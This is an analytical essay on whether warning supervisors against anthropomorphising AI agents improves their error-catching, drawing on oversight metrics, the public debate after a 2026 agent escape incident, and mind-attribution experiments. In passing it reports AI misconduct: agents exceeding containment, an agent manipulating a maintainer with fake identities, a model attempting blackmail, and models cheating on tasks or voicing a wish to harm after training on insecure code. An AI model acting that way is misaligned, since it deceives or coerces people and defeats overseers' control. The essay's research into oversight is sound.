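# Whether telling users not to anthropomorphise AI agents changes how they oversee them

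## The advice, and how oversight is measured

People who supervise AI agents are often told not to think of the agents as persons, in the expectation that they will then check the work better. Suppose an AI agent drafts a budget by collecting last year's figures, applying the planning guidelines and writing the commentary. The firm has told the finance manager who must approve it that the agent is software, not a colleague. The manager reads the draft, corrects two lines and signs. It is far from obvious that the firm's reminder left fewer mistakes in the signed budget. Nobody seems to have published a trial that gives supervisors this instruction and then counts the errors they catch, so the evidence has to come from related experiments, some of which resemble the manager's situation much more closely than others.

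An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps and takes actions, such as editing files or sending messages, rather than only answering. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the difference with the example of scheduling a meeting. Assistive software suggests times and a person sends the invitations, while a more autonomous system books the meeting itself, logs what it did and notifies the user. As agents do more by themselves, more of the supervisor's job is reviewing work they have already produced or actions they have already taken.

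*Anthropomorphism* means attributing human characteristics, such as feelings, intentions or character, to something that is not human. The advice against it varies in strength. The essay *Three Inverse Laws of AI* gives the bluntest version, on the grounds that anthropomorphism distorts judgement: "Humans must not anthropomorphise AI systems." The Ethics Centre's *Machine without a ghost* gives a milder one, which is to resist the habit where it leads to wrong assumptions about an AI's intentions. For managers, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) states the advice in its title. Of the 1,261 managers in human resources and finance surveyed in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), 31% reported that their leadership does present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% that their organisation lists AI agents on its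 organisational or workflow charts.

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* gives the usual reasoning that realistic voices, named personas and emotional expression make a system seem more human and more trustworthy, and can lead users to rely on it too heavily. If so, making the system seem less human should reduce this excess reliance, but that inference needs more support than it usually gets.

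### From the instruction to the errors caught

The advice works only if three things happen in turn. It has to change what the manager believes about the agent. The new belief has to make the manager check more carefully. And the closer checking has to catch errors the manager would otherwise have missed.

The instruction can fail at any of these steps. The manager may already have known that the agent was software, so the instruction didn't change what they believed. Or the belief may change, but the manager has six budgets to clear by noon and checks exactly as before. The instruction could even reduce checking, since people tend to expect software to add up correctly, and a manager who thinks "it's only a program" may not check the arithmetic. Careful checking can also miss errors. If the agent used an out-of-date headcount and the draft doesn't show where the number came from, an hour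 of rereading will not reveal the mistake.

A study of one link therefore doesn't establish the next. Suppose an instruction changes the beliefs of half the managers who read it, half of those check harder, and half of those who check harder find an extra error. Only one manager in eight then catches an extra error, though a study that measured only beliefs would have found a large effect. A notice that a draft came from software could also make people more careful without changing their view of the agent, because it reminds them that someone worries about mistakes in the draft. So a trial that found people caught more errors would also have to measure beliefs before anyone could attribute the improvement to a change in belief.

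In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers who described language models as tools also described more human review, narrower tasks and clearer ownership of the final decision. This fits the advice, but it doesn't show that thinking of a model as a tool makes people check it more. The participants were describing their own practice, and they also said they designed workflows to keep the model in a subordinate role. Their review habits may just as easily have led them to see the model as a tool.

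European law also relies on awareness. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to report, instead of checking other evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, stress that the bias can persist even when people have contradictory information in front of them. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that individual, motivational and organisational factors cause the bias as well as the system's design, and that the provider has the duty to enable awareness while the bias occurs at the organisation using the system. They ask whether the law should regulate the risk directly instead of only requiring awareness of it. The same doubt applies to the manager's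 reminder, which addresses what a person has in mind but doesn't change the deadline or supply the missing source.

### Saying "it wants" and believing it

*Mind attribution* is the part of anthropomorphism that involves judging that a thing knows, wants, intends or feels. It is hard to identify because people use mental words for machines without meaning much by them.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard account of why they do. His paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict what a chess-playing computer will do, which he called stances. From the *physical stance*, one predicts from the machine's actual state and the laws of nature, for example that it will not respond because it is unplugged. From the *design stance*, one predicts from what its makers built it to do, assuming it works as designed. From the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational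 agent with information and goals, and works out its most reasonable move given both. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the physical or design stance.

All three stances apply to the budget. A failed server will stop the draft halfway through (physical). The agent's makers built it to reuse last year's layout, so it will probably carry over a department that has since closed (design). Its instructions set a spending ceiling, so it will trim the contingency fund to get under it (intentional). Predictions from the design stance fail when something malfunctions, while those from the intentional stance fail when the design is weak, because they depend on the system doing the sensible thing.

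None of this requires the machine to have a mind. Dennett called doubts about whether the computer really has beliefs "misplaced", because a player will make the same predictions whether they think of its beliefs and desires or of its information store and goal specifications. People can also switch stances at will, taking the intentional stance when they play against the computer and the physical stance when they repair it.

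An engineer who says that the agent "wants" to stay under the budget ceiling may be using harmless shorthand for a fact about its instructions. A manager who says the same thing might also believe, for instance, that the agent cares about the budget and would have admitted to guessing any figure. That manager may leave guessed figures unchecked, because they expect the agent to have mentioned them.

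Advice against anthropomorphism often fails to separate how people talk about an agent from what they expect of it. Gajria (2026), in *AI does not ‘say.’*, objects to colleagues who report in meetings that they put a question into AI and "it says this", which is mainly a complaint about wording. *Three Inverse Laws of AI* forbids attributing intentions to AI. Read literally, this rules out both the engineer's shorthand and the manager's mistake. Staff could stop using such phrases within a week and still expect the agent to tell them when it is guessing. Whether the intentional stance helps or hinders a supervisor is a separate question that does not depend on vocabulary.

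The distinction also makes belief awkward to measure. Schellen and Wykowska (2019), in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, treat anthropomorphism as the broader notion, covering all sorts of human traits, and the intentional stance as the narrower strategy of explaining behaviour by mental states. Asking people which stance they took requires introspection, which they call notoriously unreliable. They describe a questionnaire that avoids the direct question. It shows photographs of a humanoid robot, the iCub, looking at three coins, and respondents choose whether the robot thinks it deserves more or is counting. But the answers are judgements about a pictured scene, and may not match what the same person thinks while working with a real machine.

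### Scoring a review

*Oversight* here means a person checking, correcting, stopping or approving an AI agent's work. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe it as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce risk, and judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. By either standard, feeling more vigilant does not by itself make a manager's oversight more effective.

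Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to work: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and combining human and machine so that the pair outperforms either alone. Error detection is the easiest to score if someone knows which items are wrong. In ordinary work, often nobody knows this, which is one reason Laux and Ruschemeier expect automation bias to be hard to prove in a legal dispute. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves.

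Suppose a budget contains 20 planted errors. A reviewer flags 16 items, and 8 of those are real errors. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are real errors, 8 out of 16, or 0.50. *Recall* is the share of real errors that the reviewer flagged, 8 out of 20, or 0.40. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × (0.50 × 0.40) / (0.50 + 0.40) ≈ 0.44

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. Someone who correctly flags one of 20 errors and flags nothing else has perfect precision and a recall of 0.05. The ordinary average of those is above 0.5, but F1 is about 0.10, which better reflects a review that missed 19 errors. An F1 of 0.44 is a realistic score. In the experiment that Wiles and colleagues ran alongside their survey, it was the average among managers whose organisations list AI agents on their organisation charts, when the researchers told them that an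 AI tool had drafted the documents.

Many studies of AI use measure something easier than oversight, such as trust or reliance. *Trust* is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. *Reliance* is acting on an AI's output; over-reliance is accepting the output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Trust and reliance can differ completely, as when a manager rates an agent as untrustworthy and then, short of time, approves everything it wrote. Skill is distinct from both. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) notes that self-report captures what people believe about their skill, and that knowing AI models make things up differs from catching an invention in one's own work under time pressure.

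Agreement with the AI at least records behaviour, but it can hide how well reviewers find errors. Suppose the budget has 100 items, 20 of them wrong. One reviewer flags 16 of the wrong items, and another flags 16 correct ones. Both accept 84% of the agent's work, but the first has a recall of 0.80 and the second has a recall of 0.

A similar trap lies in wait for any intervention that makes people warier. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, a method for separating how well a person tells errors from correct items from how readily they call something an error. Peh and colleagues apply the same method to the checking of AI-assisted work. The hit rate is the share of errors flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items flagged. Converting each rate to its position on a standard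 normal curve and subtracting the second from the first gives a measure of discrimination called d′ ("d-prime"). Here are four possible reviews of the 100-item budget:

| Reviewer | Errors flagged (of 20) | Correct items flagged (of 80) | Precision | Recall | F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| More suspicious | 12 | 18 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
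| More discerning | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Flags everything | 20 | 80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | none |

The suspicious reviewer catches 50% more errors than the original one, so a study that counted only errors caught would report a success. But this reviewer is no better at telling a wrong figure from a right one, and raises more than twice as many false alarms. As Peh and colleagues put it, a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion". F1 partly guards against this, but it still rises from 0.44 to 0.48. It also ignores the correct items that a reviewer rightly leaves alone, so it depends on the share of items that are errors. If the same 20 errors were in a document of only 40 items, flagging every item would earn an F1 of 0.67.

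More suspicion can still be worthwhile. Peh and colleagues show that the right threshold for flagging depends on how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a missed error and a false alarm are equally harmful, the original reviewer does better than the suspicious one, with 20 mistakes against 26. If a missed error is four times as harmful and is counted as four mistakes, the suspicious reviewer does better, with a total of 50 against 56. The discerning reviewer beats both in either case, with totals of 16 and 40. Greater discernment is therefore the improvement to look for when someone reports that an instruction made people check better.

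People can also easily express suspicion through *escalation*, which means passing work to another person for further review instead of settling it themselves. Wiles and colleagues told some managers that an AI tool had drafted the documents. Of these managers, 98% asked for an additional review when there was no penalty for asking, compared with 45% when unnecessary requests carried a penalty.

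## Arguments that thinking of an agent as a person hurts or helps its supervisor

The firm tells its finance manager that the budget agent is only software because it expects a manager who thinks of the agent as a person to check its work less well. There are good arguments for that expectation, but also for the view that people who refuse to see agents in human terms will fail to foresee what agents do. People on both sides argued in public between August and October 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing acted outside their intended limits in a security incident involving Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets.

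### The dispute over "civilizations"

In *The rise and fall of agent civilizations*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) retold the incident for general readers. He described groups of agents as civilizations, called the shutdown of agents a form of death, and compared two of the agents to Philip II of Macedon and Alexander the Great. Olson (2026) writes in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that neither of the technical reports Patel was explaining mentions civilizations.

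The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected within a day. He had already argued in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (Seth, 2026) that consciousness probably belongs to living things and not to computation. In his new post, which Marcus (2026) reprinted at length in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, he insisted that agents "do not experience anything" and so cannot want things, become giddy or die. Seth thought the language distracts from lax containment and testing, leads people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights. The third harm matters for other reasons, but it has little to do with whether a manager finds a wrong figure.

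Patel replied that he saw no value in avoiding the language of intention for behaviour that is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts", as Wright (2026) quotes him in *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. Olson quotes the same sentence with "difficult" in place of "impossible", which makes the claim much weaker. If human terms are merely convenient, people could give them up and accept clunkier conversation, as Olson recommends. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated the incident, leaned towards the weaker version. He told Axios (*Making sense of anthropomorphic AI*, 2026) that the agents aren't human but that it is "extremely hard" to discuss the incident without such language.

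In October the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli addressed this question for reporters in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*. She cited a warning from the Associated Press that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". It advised reporters to cover instead what a system does, how well it performs, who made it and whom it may affect. That advice is sensible for someone informing the public but less obviously useful to the finance manager, who knows who built the agent and needs to know which line of the budget is wrong. Most of the dispute was likewise about public descriptions of AI, and nobody in it counted the errors supervisors caught.

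AI developers also disagree with one another. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, understands the temptation to use human terms but maintains that the technology is a tool. An OpenAI researcher known online as Roon thinks that picturing "guys living in computers" will prepare people better for what is coming. At Google DeepMind, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh wants researchers to drop words such as "self-sacrificing", while Henry Shevlin, another philosopher there, warns of "insufficient anthropomorphism". Hurley concludes that a person's employer doesn't predict their view, except partly at Anthropic, where researchers mostly favour human terms.

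### How human terms could weaken a check

Olson borrows the critic Steven Poole's word "unspeak" for phrases that slip an argument into a description without anyone having made it. Suppose someone tells the finance manager that the agent "understood" the planning guidelines. A person who understood them would apply them on page nine as well as page one, and would ask about an ambiguous rule. The manager may therefore check page one, find it correct and skim the rest. But the agent's success on page one may be much weaker evidence about page nine than it would be for a person.

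The manager may also assume good faith. When a colleague writes "I confirmed the headcount with HR", most managers take it as fairly good evidence that the colleague did so. But Newport points out in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* that the reasoning a model writes down doesn't necessarily reflect what produced its answer. Politeness may also make the manager reluctant to ask for more changes, since sending a colleague's draft back for a third time is awkward in a way that recalculating a spreadsheet isn't.

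Eryk Salvaggio argues in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* that a thousand agents may be one model run a thousand times. Their outputs vary, but within similar ranges, so using more agents can add chances to catch a mistake or just repeat the same one. Suppose three agents review a budget and each misses one error in five. If they miss errors independently, the probability that all three miss a given error is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or less than 1%. If they are copies that miss exactly the same errors, the probability is still 20%. Real copies presumably fall somewhere in between. A manager who thinks of the agents as three colleagues will tend to assume a probability close to 1%.

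These arguments all assume that the imagined person is competent and honest. Patel's account was extremely anthropomorphic, and it portrayed the agents as conspirators. Salvaggio complains that attributing a mind to the system makes it seem "much scarier than what it is". A manager who thought of the budget agent as a schemer would presumably check every line. So the usual claim that human terms make people trust agents too much depends on what sort of person they imagine. An experiment that compared only "software" with "trusted colleague" could not separate the effect of imagining a person from the effect of trusting one. It would need a third group, who are told that the agent is something like a contractor nobody has worked with before.

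### Whether human terms hide the people responsible

Several critics are more concerned with blame. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that attributing intent to the models lets OpenAI absolve itself and makes its products look powerful. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, likewise thinks anthropomorphism protects serious technical blunders from scrutiny. The economist Christian Catalini, whom Wright quotes, says it directs attention to "the wrong problem and the wrong solution", because the cause is the incentives of companies racing for a lead.

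Goedecke (2026) replies in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that whether the agents have minds is unrelated to whether OpenAI is to blame. If overenthusiastic interns had caused the incident, nobody would need to show that interns are mindless in order to blame OpenAI. This is surely right logically, since employers are responsible for what their employees do, and employees certainly have minds. But the critics are mostly concerned with attention, which the intern example doesn't address. Readers absorbed in the agents' motives may never ask about safeguards, or about the warning signs that, as Olson notes, OpenAI admits it had spotted months earlier.

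People can also lose track of who is responsible without describing an AI agent in human terms. *Going rogue* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford on "accountability laundering", in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the end user can each blame another person or company. They can do this just as easily if they all call the system a tool. Khlaaf suspects that companies find talk of autonomy convenient. Altman's insistence on the word "tool" does not fit well with that suspicion, although a company can benefit from both descriptions at different times.

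A developer's escape from blame doesn't directly make the finance manager read a budget less carefully. For that to happen, the manager has to feel less answerable for the draft because "the agent" prepared it, a shift that Wiles and colleagues measured in their experiment with managers. In theory, thinking of the agent as an employee might instead remind managers of their duty to supervise, since they answer for their staff. People can also blame software they don't think of as a person, as in the old excuse "the computer got it wrong".

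### The case for predicting agents in human terms

Goedecke mainly argues that treating AI agents as human-like predicts their behaviour better than treating them as mere text machines. During the incident, some agents cooperated for the benefit of the group, some gave others directions and some refused to take part. He says that thinking of agents as broadly human-like explains all of these behaviours, whereas thinking of them as ordinary programs requires a new explanation for each. He gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, where "It is trying to protect its king" explains a move better than "it is multiplying numbers".

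This repeats Dennett's chess argument, and Goedecke cites him. Dennett judged a stance by whether it predicts behaviour, and the intentional stance does predict Stockfish's moves. But that doesn't support the further claim that the system resembles a human, since Stockfish protects its king without getting flustered or doing favours for friends.

Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) try to supply the missing reason in *The Persona Selection Model*. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict human-written text, and doing this well requires it to model the people and characters in that text. Later training refines one character, which they call the Assistant. They argue that because users mostly deal with this character, its traits explain much of what the system does. They compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's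 story.

When researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code, the models also began to express a desire to harm people, although nothing in the coding tasks mentioned this. This broader change did not appear when the researchers used the same code examples but changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code. The difference is hard to explain except by the sort of character who would write the code in each case: someone malicious in the first, and someone following instructions in the second.

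*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarises work in which another Anthropic team found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts such as "desperate" and "calm". Finding a pattern proves little by itself, since Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, recovered a rough map of the world from an untrained neural network. But the Anthropic team also tested whether changing the patterns changed the model's behaviour. When they artificially strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model cheated more often on programming tasks it could not solve honestly, and when they strengthened "calm" it cheated less.

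In one of those tasks the "desperate" pattern rose after each failed attempt. This suggests that supervisors should look harder at work an agent hands in after several failures. A purely rational agent might also cheat once it had learned that the honest route was closed, so the need for extra scrutiny doesn't alone show that agents are human-like. The intervention is better evidence because it changed the pattern but not the task. In some cases, though, strengthening the "desperate" pattern led to more cheating while the written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so a supervisor who looked for signs of stress, as they would in a person, would have seen none.

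Shevlin's worry about insufficient anthropomorphism applies most directly to supervision. He says people who think of these systems just as tools will imagine them as more inert, passive and dumb than they are. Seth said of a different incident, involving Anthropic's models, that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That may be true in a causal sense, but a manager who hears it could easily conclude that an agent stays within its instructions, and never look for a file it changed without being asked. Ahmed describes a case from Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent created fake online identities to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused. A reviewer who expects software only to malfunction has little reason to wonder whether an agent is trying to manipulate them.

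### Explaining an event is easier than predicting it

Goedecke counts two opposite behaviours as human-like, since some agents sacrificed themselves for the group and others refused to cooperate. He is right about both, but a theory that fits either outcome predicted neither, unless it could have identified beforehand which agents would refuse. He adds that people who expected human-like AI foresaw coordinated, self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009, while sceptics were still mocking the idea of working agents in 2025. He concedes that this comparison is partly unfair, because a system's capability is different from how human-like it is. The forecast was also about AI in general, whereas a supervisor has to predict what a particular agent will do with a particular task. Even an independent investigator's account of the incident, in Planned Obsolescence, is titled *The Hugging Face attack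 surprised me*.

Seth's alternative does no better on this test. He writes that agents do what their code tells them to do, as water finds its way down a slope. That would have been equally true if the agents had stayed within their limits. Catalini's explanation is more useful. Axios quotes him as saying that the agents were solving the problem "we repeatedly benchmaxxed them on", meaning that developers had repeatedly trained them to score well on tests. A supervisor can predict from this that an agent will pursue the score even when that conflicts with what the developer wants.

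Catalini uses the design stance, and I think Goedecke needed to show that the intentional stance works better than that. His Stockfish example instead compares the intentional stance with a description of arithmetic, which is close to the physical stance and which nobody would use to predict a chess move. A fair test would be to describe a task to people before an agent attempts it and have them write down what they expect it to do. Half would reason about what someone with the agent's character would do, and half about what its training rewarded. Scoring their forecasts against what the agent did would show which approach predicts better, and for which tasks.

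### Aims and mistakes

Human terms could still do worse in that comparison for what agents get wrong, even if they do better for what agents attempt. Marks and colleagues say this about their own model, which predicts human-like intentions, because an AI system's capabilities limit how well it carries them out. They mention AI systems that gave 9.11 as larger than 9.9 despite generally having advanced mathematical skills. A person with those skills would hardly ever make this mistake. This example may soon be out of date, but the mismatch matters for review because people tend to check a competent colleague's difficult judgements and not the easy sums.

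Marks and colleagues reconcile such slips with their account by comparing them to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not know the right figure. Either way, the author is still writing a character, so the slip doesn't refute their account. This defence seems reasonable, but it means that a supervisor can't predict where the slips will be from knowing the character. Dennett had already identified this weakness, noting that the intentional stance relies on the system doing the sensible thing. Later experiments have measured how badly people predict AI mistakes.

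Predictions of an agent's aims can fail too. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they take seriously the possibility that the underlying model has goals of its own that the Assistant's character wouldn't reveal. Shalizi and Farrell (2026), in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, raise a different problem. They regard agents as stores of human writing that can act out what they contain, rather than as minds or parrots. Since the writing includes every kind of story, an agent can "veer unexpectedly from one role" to another. They cite a version of Claude that tried to blackmail people, behaviour that Anthropic traced to internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on survival. On this view, the manager might predict a helpful assistant's behaviour correctly for weeks and then be badly wrong when its role changes. Weeks of steady behaviour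 would be much better evidence of a human colleague's character.

### Using the stance without believing in a mind

The two camps often misunderstood each other because one was defending a way of predicting agents, while the other was attacking a belief about what agents are. Goedecke says that Hamlet wants justice although Hamlet is only words on a page, and that "an AI agent wanted X" needn't mean more than that. He also thinks it isn't obvious that AIs lack consciousness, but his predictive argument doesn't depend on this. Marks and colleagues are willing to attribute beliefs to the Assistant but warn against attributing them to the underlying model. Anthropic says that its findings on emotion concepts don't show whether models feel anything.

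Seth's list of objectionable phrases mixes claims about what agents assume with claims about what they feel. It includes Patel's remarks that the agents "naturally assumed" something and that time probably felt to them like a week of banging their heads against a wall. If the budget agent "assumed" that last year's headcount was current, the manager can predict that every salary line will be wrong in the same direction, and check. If the week "felt" long to the agent, the manager can't infer anything about the budget, unless "felt" refers to something measurable, such as the patterns Anthropic found.

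It is unclear whether people can keep the method separate from the belief in practice. Wright does so deliberately, using "groupthink" and "altruism" to describe the agents while denying that they are conscious. Olson's argument about smuggled assumptions implies that many readers will not. If Olson is right, a manager who starts using such words as useful shorthand could come to expect honesty from the agents.

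### Predictions that an experiment could refute

Each argument implies something about what supervisors will do or how well they will forecast an agent's behaviour:

| Argument | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Human terms imply competence and good faith | Reviewers who think of the agent as a trusted colleague miss more guessed figures and simple slips than those who think of it as software | Both groups tell these errors from correct items equally well |
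| Human terms invite deference | Reviewers who think of it as a colleague notice errors but let more of them stand | Both groups correct the same share of the errors they notice |
| Human terms hide responsibility | Reviewers who blame the agent more feel less answerable and check less | Blame shifts but checking doesn't |
| Several agents seem like several people | When copies of one model agree, reviewers check less if the copies have names and job titles | Names and titles make no difference |
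| Mental words bring beliefs with them | People who practise describing an agent in mental words come to expect more honesty from it | Their expectations stay the same |
| Human terms predict agents better | People who reason about an agent's character forecast its actions better than people who reason about its training | Their forecasts are no better |
| Tools seem inert | Reviewers who think of the agent as software miss more actions that nobody asked for | They find as many as other reviewers |
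| Human terms predict aims but not mistakes | Reasoning in human terms improves forecasts of what an agent will attempt, but not of where it will slip | It improves both, or neither |

The arguments on both sides can be right, because they concern different errors. Suppose a budget contains ten arithmetic slips and ten changes that nobody requested. Managers who think of the agent as software might catch seven slips and three unrequested changes, while managers who think of it as a colleague catch three slips and seven unrequested changes. Both groups catch half of the errors. A trial that reported only the total would find that telling managers not to anthropomorphise the agent made no difference, although it had changed which errors remained in the signed budget.

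## Laboratory tests of whether people attribute minds automatically

All of these predictions assume that managers can change how they think of an agent when their firm asks them to, which may not be true. Psychologists call a mental process *automatic* when it starts without intention, needs little attention and is hard to stop. Reading is automatic for most people, who can't look at a word in their own language without reading it, even when told not to. If seeing a mind in an agent is automatic in the same way, the finance manager cannot obey the firm's instruction.

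The word "automatic" covers four properties that can occur separately. A practised driver changes gear with hardly any effort but can stop as soon as someone asks. A person who blushes usually knows it and still can't stop. Each property would affect the manager differently, and each needs its own kind of experiment:

| Property | What it would mean for the manager | What an experiment has to do |
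|---|---|---|
| Unintended | Thinks of the agent as a person without having decided to | Give neutral instructions and see whether people bring up minds |
| Unaware | Doesn't notice doing so | Compare how people behave with what they report |
| Effortless | Does so just as readily when busy | Occupy people with a second task |
| Uncontrollable | Can't stop, even on request | Ask people to stop |

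Only the last property would make the instruction impossible to follow. If managers attribute a mind to an agent without intending to or noticing, they may agree with the instruction but fail to see when it applies. If thinking of the agent as software takes more effort than thinking of it as a person, the instruction will work least well when managers are busiest.

### Moving shapes and faces

In 1944 the psychologists Heider and Simmel made a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around, in and out of a box. They showed it twice to 34 people and asked them to "write down what happened in the picture". Only one person described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. The rest wrote about living beings, in most cases people. In a second experiment the researchers told viewers to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, and asked them what kind of person the big triangle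 was and why the two triangles fought. Those answers can't show that people see persons unprompted, because the instructions told viewers to see them.

The first experiment is good evidence that the response is unintended, but it leaves the other properties open. Viewers could take as long as they liked, so the results don't show whether the response takes effort. Nobody asked them to try to see only triangles, so the results don't show whether they could suppress it either. Viewers could also have written that the big triangle "chased" the little one because that is much quicker than listing their positions and speeds, just as an engineer might say for convenience that the budget agent "wants" to stay under its ceiling.

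Wiese, Metta and Wykowska (2017), in *Robots As Intentional Agents*, call mind perception "highly automatic". They cite evidence that people distinguish agents with minds from those without in a few hundred milliseconds, and that merely looking at suitable images activates brain regions involved in social thinking. However, the triggers they list are human-like faces and lifelike movement, and they accept that people might not automatically attribute inner states to artificial agents such as Siri. Even a face may need to look quite human before people see a mind behind it. Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016), in *Seeing Minds in Others*, had 160 people rate how much of a mind they saw in faces that changed in small steps from a mechanical robot to a humanoid one and then to a man or woman. The ratings stayed flat from mechanical to humanoid, and rose only once human features appeared. The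 budget agent has no face and doesn't move, so if the manager sees a mind in it, the cause is probably what it writes.

### Politeness to desktop computers

Experiments with desktop computers come closer to the manager's situation, because those computers communicated in text. In their book *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) concluded from these experiments that all people respond socially to media, automatically and unconsciously. They thought that human brains evolved when only living creatures behaved socially, and so have no separate way of reacting to a machine that does.

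One of the best-known experiments relies on the fact that people who ask for an opinion of their own work usually get a kinder answer than a third party would. In 1994 Clifford Nass and two colleagues had Stanford students learn facts about American culture from a computer, take a test, and read an assessment in which the computer praised its own teaching. Ten students then rated the computer's performance on the same machine, and another ten rated it on an identical machine in a different room. The programmers had avoided obvious human touches, so the computer called itself "this computer" and never "I". *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports that the ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as though the students were being polite to the first computer.

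Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed this and similar experiments, including some in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers. They concluded that people apply social rules mindlessly. Part of the evidence is that participants deny doing so. Nass and Yen, in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, describe people who insisted that a computer's apparent gender had not influenced them when it had.

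Denials like that are evidence that people are unaware of the response only if researchers ask about the behaviour itself, as in Nass and Yen's example. Someone who says "please" to a voice assistant can truthfully deny that it is a person, and would probably still admit to saying "please".

Reeves and Nass also distinguished these social responses from anthropomorphism, by which they meant the conscious belief that a machine has human characteristics. They thought this belief takes effort and tends not to occur when people are tired or distracted. If they are right, the firm's instruction may address a belief that doesn't cause the social responses. A manager could sincerely agree that the agent is software and still feel awkward about rejecting its third draft.

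Heyselaar tested whether the politeness still exists by repeating the 1994 experiment with 132 people, using the original scripts. Ratings averaged 5.7 on both the same computer and the other one. With that sample, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so the result is strong evidence against an effect as large as the original, though the study could have missed a small one. The original researchers had also found that ratings varied less from person to person on the same computer, which they took as a sign of white lies. Heyselaar did not find this difference in variation.

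Heyselaar acknowledges an alternative explanation, that people today may assume all computers are connected and so may have been polite on both machines. Consistent with this, both new averages are close to the original "polite" score of 5.6. But comparing absolute scores between Californian students in the 1990s and Dutch students in 2022 is risky. A third group rating the computer on paper might have helped settle the matter, but the new study left out this part of the original.

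Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to technology only while it is new. On this view, staff would stop being polite to AI agents as they got used to them, whatever the firm told them. The earlier studies fit this explanation less well than Heyselaar suggests. Those that found social responses include tests of a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot asking for help in 2016. Those that failed to find them include tests of robots in 2021 and of a text chatbot in 2003, even though few people had much experience of chatbots then. Unless researchers measure each participant's familiarity with the technology, they can call it new whenever the effect appears.

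Other experiments show that people's beliefs about a machine influence how they respond to it. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) gave everyone an identical session at a computer, but told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) changed people's social displays by labelling an interviewer as a human or a computer. *One size fits all?* (2026) reports that people acted less considerately towards robots than towards humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. The effects of labels and beliefs suggest that cues alone do not drive people's responses.

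### Choosing a mental or a mechanical description

Researchers now call the questionnaire about the iCub robot and its coins the InStance test. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* It has 34 scenes, each made up of three photographs. For each scene, 106 Italian speakers moved a slider between a mental explanation and a mechanical one. Their answers leaned towards the mechanical, but they also gave a substantial number of mental explanations.

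Purely mechanical descriptions were hard to write. Before the study, 14 people with philosophy degrees rated the sentences, without seeing the pictures, from 0 (totally mechanical) to 10 (totally mental). The mental sentences averaged 8.2, but the supposedly mechanical ones averaged 4.3, and the researchers had to revise 15 pairs. The firm's staff may have the same trouble describing the budget agent without mental words.

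People's answers also depend on what the robot is doing. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave the scenes to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 that worked best as a test. On a scale where 100 is fully mental, scenes of the robot interacting with a human averaged 51, and scenes of the same robot alone averaged 31. Similarly, a manager might say that an agent "wants" something when it haggles with a supplier by email, but that it "calculates" when it fills in a spreadsheet.

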